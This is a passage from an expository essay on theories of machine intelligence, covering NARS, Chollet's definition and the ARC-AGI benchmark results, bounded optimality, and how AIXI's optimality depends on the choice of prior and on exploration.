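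Mathematics offers some evidence, because a proof is new knowledge that other people can check. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced an argument that settled a question about factorials, problem 728 on a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Harmonic's program Aristotle turned the argument into a formal proof that the proof checker Lean accepted. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that the AI had worked more or less autonomously after some feedback on a first attempt, and noted that similar results by similar methods already existed. Lean's check shows that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still had to decide whether that statement was what Erdős meant, since his wording was unclear.

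The following month, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research whose answers they had proved but not released. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten and at first believed that six were likely to be correct, but withdrew that judgement on one after other mathematicians examined it. Human experts, who are slower than Lean and can miss errors, checked the attempts.

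In both cases people chose the questions, so neither result meets the condition that Deutsch gave Altman. Proving a much harder theorem would not meet it either if someone had given the machine the problem. The Erdős proof resembles Popper's account of how knowledge grows, since one program made a conjecture and another could reject it. Popper's method seems to work well enough inside a machine whose goal comes from outside, at least where a proof checker can criticise the conjectures. No such checker exists for a theory of quantum gravity, which would also have to survive experiments.

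## The case for defining intelligence by limited resources

AIXI starts with no data, but it has unlimited time and memory to work out what its observations mean. Some researchers who share Hutter's wish for a general theory of intelligence think this makes AIXI the wrong ideal. In their view, a system needs intelligence because it is short of time, memory or data, so a theory that assumes unlimited resources leaves out the main problem. They disagree about which shortage belongs in the definition.

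### Wang's definition and NARS

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with "insufficient knowledge and resources", a phrase that *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022) quotes. The condition applies to a system that has fixed processing power and storage, must respond in real time, and may receive new information or questions at any moment. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it has a procedure that always produces the answer in time. AIXI meets only half the condition, because it lacks knowledge but can consider every program before it acts.

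Wang has been developing his own system, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), since the 1980s. Its logic has nine levels, which *DriftScript* (2026) lists, from simple statements such as "a robin is a kind of bird" up to planning and self-monitoring. NARS has no permanent axioms and can revise any belief. Each belief carries two numbers, a frequency f and a confidence c:

f = w⁺ / w and c = w / (w + 1)

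Here w is the amount of evidence about the statement, and w⁺ is the part that supports it. Nine supporting observations and none against give a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. Confidence can approach 1 but never reaches it, because new evidence could always arrive.

Suppose NARS has two beliefs, that robins are birds and that robins fly, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. Its induction rule, which Wang sets out in his 2013 textbook *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, tentatively concludes that birds fly. The product of the two confidences, 0.81, is the amount of evidence for this conclusion. NARS then adds the same two beliefs about swans, and finally the beliefs that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly, each also with confidence 0.9.

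| Evidence so far | Supporting evidence | Total evidence | Frequency of "birds fly" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Robins and swans | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Robins, swans and penguins | 1.62 | 2.43 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The penguins lower the frequency but raise the confidence, because NARS now has more evidence for a weaker generalisation. A single probability would not show this difference. NARS also does not have time to combine all its beliefs, so it gives each one a priority, works mostly on those with high priority, and removes the least important when its memory fills up. Its answers can therefore improve if the user waits.

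According to *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024), the rules of NARS are meant to avoid unwarranted assumptions such as prior probabilities. However, the 1 in the NARS confidence formula, which users can change, acts as a prior. To make a decision, NARS combines f and c into one "expectation", c(f − ½) + ½, which equals (w⁺ + ½)/(w + 1). A Bayesian who starts with the Jeffreys prior, a standard prior for an unknown rate, gets the same number from the same evidence. The paper also finds that NARS often gives results close to those of the probabilistic inference program in OpenCog when little is known about how common each kind of thing is.

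NARS is working software, and people have connected it to other programs. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) describes what was apparently its first use for real-time visual reasoning. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents reasoning problems translated from English into the input language of NARS. It includes only problems for which NARS gave the known answer, so the collection tests how well other programs translate but provides little evidence of how well NARS reasons. After four decades, no version of NARS has learned anything like the range of skills that language models have. This is not a failure under Wang's definition, which specifies the conditions a system must work under but not how well it must perform. A system could meet the definition and still perform badly at every task.

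### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, wanted a definition that people could turn into a test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He did not want to measure skill itself, because a developer can give a system almost any skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. The core of his formula is a ratio, averaged over tasks:

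difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

"Priors" here means all the knowledge a system has at the start, not just probabilities. A system scores well if it starts with little knowledge, gets little practice, and can still handle situations very different from its examples. Chollet measures all three quantities by program length, as Kolmogorov did, so his measure is no more computable than Legg and Hutter's.

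Two of Chollet's requirements count against the Legg-Hutter score. One is that a measure must control for priors and experience. The score adds up reward regardless of how the agent became able to earn it. Suppose one chess program learns to play well in 200 games, while another plays equally well from its first move because its designers gave it 50 million recorded games. The second earns more reward over its lifetime, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent. No program can store solutions to every computable environment, but the simplest environments have most of the weight, so a program with stored solutions to those could still score well.

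Chollet also requires a measure to specify its range of tasks. He thinks general AI should be tested on tasks that people can do, and should start with about the same basic knowledge as people. Legg and Hutter instead average over all computable environments, most of which would mean nothing to a person.

Chollet's definition limits data but not computation. A machine that learned from a single example after a billion years of calculation would do extremely well on it. In theory, AIXI would too, because it has very little built-in knowledge and gets as much as it can out of each observation. Chollet's argument is therefore a better objection to the Legg-Hutter score than to AIXI.

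*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) points out another difficulty. A trained system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero, but it would be odd to say it has no intelligence. The paper therefore measures what a system has already learned separately from how efficiently it learns.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most AI systems scored below 20 per cent until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). A second version combined several rules in each puzzle, and the winner of its 2025 competition scored 24 per cent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 per cent on the first version and 90.4 per cent on the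 second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid, in March 2026. According to *Schema* (2026), the foundation published 25 of the games, tests models on another 55, and keeps the last 55 for competitions. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what each action does and how to win. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the machine needs a, the machine scores (h/a)² for that level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of a machine that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10, and so scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and reasoning between actions does not lower the score.

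The human figures come from about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for skill at puzzles. Between them, they solved every game. At launch, the standard for each game was the second-best result among ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described it as the median number of actions among the players who completed the level. The median is easier to beat, but it still excludes everyone who gave up.

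The standard harness in the table is the software ARC Prize uses to connect every model to the games in the same way. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other column gives results with settings from the model's developer, which preserve its hidden reasoning between actions and summarise older material when the record gets long. The standard-harness figures for the three models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol come from Alberto Romero's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

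| Model | Standard harness | Developer's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI published its higher figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in July and argued that the standard harness had held the model back. Chollet largely agreed. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An earlier experiment shows why he excluded benchmark-specific harnesses. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's designers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one.

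ARC Prize now reports both results for each model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's settings even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness at maximum effort. Keeping its earlier work helped Astra more than extra reasoning on each move did.

With OpenAI's settings and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could solve the games. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, but it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they cover only a small part of what people can learn. *Definitional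 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) had warned that tests of this kind might measure aptitude for one type of puzzle.

The scores also leave out half of Chollet's denominator, because they count a machine's experience within each game but not what it learned before. People have previous experience too, but a language model has read far more than anyone could in a lifetime, and outsiders don't know how much of its training resembled these games. Claude Opus 5, for example, appeared after the format became public. On a private set of interactive puzzles called Witness, it improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. CompressARC, a small program with no pretraining, is closer to meeting Chollet's definition, but it solves only about 20 to 34 per cent of the first and easiest ARC set. Astra's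 results are therefore good evidence that it can learn new games of this type in few actions, but they don't show how efficiently it turns all its experience into skill.

Efficiency also depends on which resource one counts. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt, before bonuses. Astra was more efficient than the typical player by number of actions, but about 27 times less efficient by cost.

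### Bennett's objection to judging software alone

Astra's score depended heavily on the software around it. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett had based an objection to AIXI on a similar dependence. He points out that a program does nothing until something interprets it. He represents the result as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the world in which the agent pursues its goals. A different interpreter can make the same software behave differently, so he regards any claim about the intelligence of f₁ alone as subjective. He calls the separation of software from its interpreter "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body.

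AIXI's interpreter is the reference machine, and the choice of machine matters far more for an agent that acts than for a predictor.

Bennett is right that claims about software should specify the machine, but depending on a machine doesn't make them subjective. A car's top speed depends on the road, but anyone can measure it on a given road.

His own proposal treats the agent as part of its environment and judges it only by its behaviour. Among the policies that fit the examples so far, he would choose the "weakest", the one that rules out the least. If a red card and a blue card have both opened a door, "use a card" is weaker than "use a red or blue card". *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) gives a proof that weaker policies are more likely to remain correct on a larger task. Suppose the examples did not cover ten outcomes, and the larger task accepts a random selection of them. A policy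 that permits eight of the ten has a one in four chance (2⁸/2¹⁰) of remaining correct, while a policy that permits three has a one in 128 chance.

The proof assumes that every selection of outcomes is equally likely. Bennett defends this on the grounds that the environment has no preference between goals. But Legg's coin example showed that equal probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. In Bennett's theory, a chosen vocabulary determines that division, so the choice of a vocabulary replaces the choice of a reference machine. He claims that his rule is optimal only once the vocabulary is fixed.

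### Bounded optimality

A definition can avoid Bennett's objection by including the machine. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) does this and also counts the time the machine takes. It starts from perfect rationality, which requires the best possible action at every moment. No real agent can achieve this outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes time. AI researchers had usually settled for programs that would eventually find the right action. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and so lose on time.

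Optimising the deliberation as well doesn't solve the problem, since deciding what to think about also takes time and may be harder than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian therefore ask for the best program instead of the best action:

l_opt = arg max_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E)

M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is the set of environments the agent may face, each with a probability. V is the average result of running program l on M in those environments. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess, and any such program is bounded-optimal even if it sometimes makes a bad move.

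One of Russell and Subramanian's examples is a machine that sorts letters and has to decide where each one goes before the next arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading addresses, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. If the procedure hasn't finished by then, the result is worth nothing. The run times and qualities in the table are theirs, and the last two columns follow from them.

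| Procedure | Run time | Quality if it finishes | Expected value | Expected value on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| B | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| C | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.455 |

B is the best choice on the slower machine and C on the faster one. Running several procedures in sequence doesn't do better on either machine. Under a theory that ignored time, C would be the best choice on both.

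The definition guarantees that a best program exists but doesn't provide a practical way to find it. Russell and Subramanian write that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for the 8-megabyte computer. They prove results for simple cases like the letter sorter, and for a weaker standard that lets a program run on a machine faster by some constant factor. For anything as complex as a general agent, the definition shifts the computation that perfect rationality required from the agent to its designer, who has to search for the best program.

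### Whether limits can be added afterwards

Defenders of universal AI can accept the need for limits and still argue that theorists should start with the unlimited case. Chess is an example in their favor. No computer can search every line of play to the end of the game, but programmers could use that full search as the ideal to approximate. They wrote programs that searched a few moves ahead and estimated how good the resulting positions were, and one such program eventually beat the world champion.

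Russell and Subramanian suspected that designs based on unlimited reasoning are poor starting points for limited machines, though they admitted they couldn't prove it. *From AGI to ASI* gives them some support. It says that simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost all realistic problems, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from better heuristics and shortcuts. It adds that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence. The ideal gave chess programmers a target to approximate, but most of their work was finding approximations that computers could run in practice.

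AIXI's Legg-Hutter score is still an upper bound for agents with limited resources, but the guarantee for prediction becomes weaker. For example, a mixture of only those programs that produce each prediction within a second still predicts about as well, on average and in the long run, as the best program in the mixture. But if the real source needs more than a second per step, even that program may predict badly.

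The guarantee for action is more fragile, because it depends on planning over the agent's whole lifetime. In Legg's example of the two agents, a planner that can look only a short way ahead would settle for the steady reward instead of searching for the larger one.

Hutter's time-limited version, AIXItl, is guaranteed to do at least as well as any program within a set length and time limit that can be proved not to overestimate its own reward. But AIXItl has to check every candidate program. With a length limit of 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ of them, so AIXItl is far from bounded-optimal, needing roughly 10³⁰ times as much computation per cycle as it allows each one.

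Bounded optimality also requires a prior. The designer of a letter sorter can estimate the probabilities in E by watching the post arrive, but nobody can do that for an agent meant to handle any environment. If the universal prior were used for E, the best program would be the one with the highest Legg-Hutter score among those the machine can run. Such a program exists because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, but which one is best would still depend on the reference machine used to define the prior.

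## Whether AIXI's optimality depends on the choice of prior

No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the expectation is calculated with AIXI's own prior. This is almost true by definition, and it doesn't establish how well AIXI does in its actual environment or whether an AIXI with a different reference machine, and so a different prior, would act at all similarly.

The choice of machine has a limited effect on prediction. If a 1,000-bit program makes machine A imitate machine B, Solomonoff induction on A has a total log loss at most about 1,000 bits higher than on B, however long the text is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no similar guarantee by constructing priors that give every computable environment some weight, as the theory requires, but make AIXI behave about as badly as an agent can.

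### A prior that makes all actions equal

One of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the indifference prior, works for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Suppose the agent has two buttons, left and right. They define a new reference machine that treats the first m bits of every program as a key. The new machine runs the rest of the program as the old one would, but swaps the agent's buttons in cycle k whenever bit k of the key is 1.

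Every old program now comes in 2^m versions of equal length, one for each key. If the old program rewarded the right button in the first cycle, half of the new versions reward the right button and half the left, so both buttons have the same expected reward. The outcome may reveal the first bit of the key, but it gives no information about the second bit. The same is true in every later cycle, so all policies have the same expected reward and AIXI may follow any of them.

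This machine is very artificial because it has no programs shorter than m bits and someone has to design it for a particular lifetime. Leike and Hutter note that prediction has a similar weakness, since Solomonoff's guarantee allows an error at each of the first m steps if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than m bits. The indifference prior therefore mainly shows that a prior can be the main influence on an agent with a short lifetime.

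### The dogmatic prior

Their other construction works however long the agent lives. Suppose a fixed policy, "always press left", earns a reward of 0.5 per cycle. The agent's prior gives a probability of 0.99 to a world in which any other action leads to zero reward forever. The remaining 0.01 goes to worlds without this punishment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the most that pressing right can be worth is

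0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Pressing left is worth 0.5, so the agent presses left. This gives a reward of 0.5 in both kinds of world, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 99 to 1, even after a million cycles. A single press of the right button followed by any reward would reduce the probability of the punishing world to zero, but the agent never presses it.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let ξ be any universal mixture and π any computable policy. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ until the agent departs from π, and then gives zero reward forever. The new prior is

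ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

After rescaling, ν makes up 1/(1 + ε) of the new mixture, or about 0.99 when ε is 0.01. This share can't change while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent sees. The agent will stop following π only if the future reward it expects from π falls to about ε or below. The new mixture still contains every computable environment, so it is a legitimate universal prior.

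A predictor with the same odds against the truth would recover quickly. If the true source has a prior probability of 0.01, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the true source by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however long the data. The predictor sees the next bit whatever it expects, so its false beliefs get tested. The agent never tests its false belief about the right button, because that belief keeps it from pressing the button. It expects a reward of 0.5 in each cycle and gets 0.5. If the right button would in fact give a reward of 1, the agent loses half the available reward in every cycle without ever making a wrong prediction.

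This can happen even when the translator between machines is short. By Leike and Hutter's count, a program of about seven bits is enough to make the dogmatic machine in this example imitate the ordinary one. Switching from the ordinary machine to the dogmatic one therefore makes little difference to a predictor, but it turns a working AIXI into one that presses the same button forever.

A dogmatic prior can also hold AIXI to a policy much worse than pressing one button. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, the policy can get only every third bit right, while random guessing would get half right. But a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if the environment is Markov and allows recovery from every mistake, and if the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

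### What remains of the optimality theorems

The Legg-Hutter score uses the same prior as AIXI, so it has the same problem. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever if it is any other. If this environment has 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The test can also favour a particular agent. Under a prior that is dogmatic about doing nothing, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

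Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds whatever the weights, but Leike and Hutter showed that it also holds for every other policy, including one that always presses left. If two policies differ, there is a history after which they choose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent chooses the first policy's action and 0 forever if it chooses any other. The second policy does worse than the first in this environment, so it can't do at least as well in every environment.

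Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory, dependent on the choice of the UTM", the universal Turing machine, though they still thought it might serve as a gold standard. Among the claims AIXI's proponents make, the result matters most to the claim that AIXI is an upper bound on intelligence. AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score on any given machine, but each machine has its own AIXI and its own ranking of agents. *From AGI to ASI* describes universal AI as "theoretically well understood". That is fair, but theorists also understand that its central measure is not unique. A statement like "this system is closer to AIXI than that one" has a definite meaning only after someone has chosen the machine.

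### Why a sensible Bayesian agent stops exploring

An agent can miss a better option even if its prior wasn't chosen to mislead it. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally, on average, in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI stops exploring too soon in some environments.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a numerical example. One button always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown cycle, then gives 1 forever. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second button never giving a reward, 1/4 to it giving rewards from the start, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting times. Each cycle of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9.

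Trying the second button once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is better than the 0.5 from never trying it. Now suppose the agent tries it at cycle 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will ever pay has fallen to 1/103. Another attempt is worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is below 0.5, so the agent never presses the button again. If the button starts giving reward at cycle 200, the agent will miss that reward for the rest of its life, even though its decision was right according to its own probabilities.

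Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether any agent could avoid such permanent mistakes. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best possible in every environment in a given class. A weakly optimal agent needs to achieve this only on average over time, so it can keep making mistakes if they become rare enough.

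No deterministic policy can meet the strong standard across all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter's proof starts with a world where "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives none. To do well there, an agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. Their second world is the same, except that a long enough run of "down" makes a reward of 1 available. The agent never makes that run, so it never finds out which world it is in.

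No deterministic computable policy meets even the weak standard, because an environment can run a copy of the policy and reward only the action it would not choose. Weakly optimal agents do exist when rewards are discounted by the usual constant factor per cycle. Lattimore and Hutter's version usually acts as if it were in the first listed environment that fits its history, but at cycle t it has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t cycles. If the agent instead looks further ahead in proportion to its age, there may be no weakly optimal policy. The agent would have to explore repeatedly, each time for as long as it had already been running, and those periods would keep its average performance from approaching the optimum.

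### Exploring at random, and what it can cost

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) presents a simpler fix. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws one environment at random from the posterior. The agent acts as if it were the true one for as long as it can usefully look ahead, and then draws again. The posterior of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and trying the actions that would be best in it. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every computable environment. This result is an average over possible histories and does not guarantee that the gap closes in each one.

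Thompson sampling also escapes the dogmatic prior. Suppose the non-punishing worlds have 1 per cent of the prior probability, and the right button gives a reward of 1 in all of them. On average, one draw in a hundred selects such a world, and the agent presses the right button. It gets a reward, which refutes the punishing world.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq meets the strong standard, provided that it doesn't plan further and further ahead as it ages. This doesn't contradict the 2011 theorem, because Inq acts partly at random. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at cycle t explores less and less often, but the expected number of explorations, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit.

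These guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent that walks into a trap with no reward and no exit counts as optimal from then on. A stricter standard would compare its total reward with what it could have earned from the beginning, but no agent can meet that standard in all environments, because some traps look harmless until the agent has entered them. Leike concluded in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that asymptotic optimality was the only objective and non-trivial standard that still applied to the general problem.

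Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything over and over, which makes asymptotic optimality a dangerous standard. Suppose the agent stops trying some sequence of actions after n attempts. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in that world attempt n + 1 would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent would fall permanently short of the best possible reward there, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The proof assumes that the true world never offers near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that could get such reward could reasonably stop exploring.

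An agent that keeps trying an action that might destroy it will eventually be destroyed. With a 1 per cent chance of destruction each time, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. It can avoid this only if destruction becomes impossible, and Cohen and colleagues regard such an agent as incapacitated. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, so he could never rule out that he was missing a great opportunity.

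AIXI's failure to explore therefore looks less like a defect. Pressing the right button would free an agent from a false threat but ruin it if the threat were real. The agent can't tell the two cases apart before pressing, so it has to rely on its prior to decide whether to take the risk.

Cohen and colleagues propose letting a mentor do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, usually maximises reward under its own beliefs but sometimes lets the mentor choose the action, more often when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never lets the mentor choose. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, and it depends on finding a mentor who will not do anything disastrous.

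### No free lunch

Treating all possible worlds as equally likely doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a prior, because it makes learning impossible. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996 and extended to search with William Macready in 1997, show that every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight.

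Suppose a predictor has seen the bits 010 and must predict the next one. Two four-bit strings begin this way, 0100 and 0101. If all four-bit strings are equally likely, the first three bits don't help to predict the fourth. The same is true after a million bits, so a method that predicts that patterns will continue is right half the time, as is one that predicts they will break. The indifference prior likewise gives no reason to prefer one action over another, because it averages equally over every way of swapping the buttons.

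Solomonoff induction avoids this result by giving simple sources more weight. Weighting all strings equally amounts to being certain that they come from a fair coin, which is only one of the many sources in the universal mixture. The theorem gives no reason to prefer equal weighting, which is a strong assumption that the past never helps predict the future. It implies that a learner has to assume something, and that this assumption cannot be derived from a general proof about learning.

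### Sterkenburg's objection

Proponents of Solomonoff induction often cite its error bound to justify Ockham's razor. The method prefers simple hypotheses and succeeds in every computable world, so a preference for simplicity appears to lead to the truth. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg rejected this argument in "Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor" (2016). He argued that the success comes from including every computable source in the mixture, and that the preference for short programs does not contribute to it.

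In the example from the first section, "alternate forever" had a prior weight of 1/32 and "alternate for six bits, then all ones" had 1/4096. Exchanging the two weights favours the more complicated hypothesis. After 010101, the new mixture gives a probability of about 96 per cent to the pattern breaking. If the next bit is 0, it refutes the hypothesis of a break, and within a few more bits "alternate forever" has the largest share of the weight. If the sequence does alternate forever, the total log loss is at most 12 bits, compared with 5 under the original weights. The proof of the bound works in both cases because it requires only a positive weight for the true source.

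Almost any weighting can be described as a preference for simplicity on some machine. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved that feeding random bits to universal machines produces exactly those mixtures that give every source a positive weight and whose weights a program can approximate from below. Sterkenburg concluded that the real assumption behind Solomonoff induction is that the world is computable in the relevant sense.

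Every prior must eventually give tiny weights to hypotheses as their complexity grows, because infinitely many hypotheses share a total weight of one. A defender can point to this limit, but it doesn't restrict how a prior orders any finite set of hypotheses, and a real learner only ever compares finitely many. Sterkenburg's objection matters little for prediction, where the assumption of computability is weak and is enough for the guarantee. It is more serious for AIXI, because an agent with the dogmatic prior makes the same assumption and still fails.

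### Looking for a natural machine

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine, since ordinary programming languages have no built-in instruction for "punish any departure from this policy forever". In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define a natural machine precisely. He imagined a random walk from one universal machine to another, with shorter translators making a move more likely, and looked for the machines where the walk would spend most of its time. He found that the walk never settles into a stable distribution, so it does not single out any machine.

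Leike and Hutter considered requiring short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. This would exclude machines with elaborate dogmas, because a machine's description has to include the whole policy. But a policy like "always press left" takes few bits to describe, so a machine with that dogma could still qualify. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine is the standard.

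Legg and Joel Veness suggested a symmetric prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. One way to build such a prior is to pair each environment with an equally probable copy in which the rewards are reversed. In the worked example, the environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after a deviation would be paired with one that gives 1 forever. Pressing right would then be worth about 0.5, and the dogma would no longer keep the agent from doing it.

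But this depends on the policy earning exactly 0.5. Suppose pressing left earns 0.9 in the threatening world and 0.1 in its partner. The agent can then rule out at least one of the two by pressing left once. If it receives 0.9, it rules out the promise, and the threat has at least 98 per cent of the probability. So although symmetry removes one obvious bias from the prior, the agent can acquire the same bias from experience.

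A 2026 result describes a kind of simplicity that depends much less on the machine. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, study statistical models with adjustable parameters. They construct a single program that picks parameter values at random from a model's prior and then generates data from them, refining the values as it goes. Since Solomonoff's sum includes this program, the universal prior predicts at least as well as the Bayesian model, up to a constant. For n independent observations from a suitable source, the code length under the universal prior is at most

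n · L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

Here L is the average loss with the best parameter values. The learning coefficient λ measures the model's effective complexity, and m is a related whole number that equals 1 in ordinary cases. For a standard model, λ is half the number of parameters. A coin of unknown bias has one parameter, so the total loss over a million tosses is about ½ × log₂ 1,000,000, or 10 bits, higher than it would be if the bias were known. The choice of machine affects only the bounded term, which stops mattering as the data grow.

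This is encouraging for prediction, although the result is only an upper bound and requires a model whose probabilities never get too close to zero. It doesn't cover agents. Replacing an ordinary machine with a dogmatic one changes code lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, however much data there is. Troiani and Murfet can ignore a constant of this kind, but it is the entire difference between the dogmatic prior and an ordinary one.

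### Learning the prior from data

Another reply is to use data to choose the machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) starts with a prior over all universal machines, called a hyperprior. Each machine predicts the sequences in a data set, and Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the machines that predict well. The updated mixture serves as the prior for new sequences. Young intends this as an ideal version of training a language model on a collection of documents. Ordinary Solomonoff induction would have to treat the whole collection as one long string.

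The method has an error bound much like Solomonoff's. If the hyperprior gives a weight of 2^−1000 to the machine that generates the data, the total excess log loss is at most 1,000 bits for the collection, or an average of at most a thousandth of a bit per document for a million documents. The choice of hyperprior therefore matters less as the data set grows.

Young also proves that mixing universal priors in this way always produces another universal prior. Hierarchical Solomonoff induction is therefore equivalent to the original method with a particular choice of universal machine, and Young acknowledges that it depends on the hyperprior just as the original depends on the machine. The hierarchical version is equally incomputable, and Young cites Sterkenburg's 2018 thesis for the finding that no computable approximation can keep any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties.

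How useful a learned prior is to an agent depends on whose experience the data record. If AIXI updated a hyperprior only on its own history of pressing left, all the machines that predicted a reward of 0.5 would keep their relative weights, including those that predict disaster for pressing right. Records of other agents who pressed right and were rewarded would provide evidence against such a disaster without AIXI taking the risk itself. They would help only if AIXI gave enough weight to worlds in which its own button works like theirs.

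## Whether AIXI and other Bayesian designs can be built

Even with a well-chosen prior, AIXI needs a sum over all programs that no computer can finish. Some researchers have tried to make it computable by keeping every program in the search but limiting how long each one runs. This keeps most of the theory's generality but still needs an impossible amount of computing power. Others have replaced the programs with a smaller family of hypotheses that an ordinary machine can handle. This has produced agents that run, but they can learn far less.

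### Running every program for a limited time

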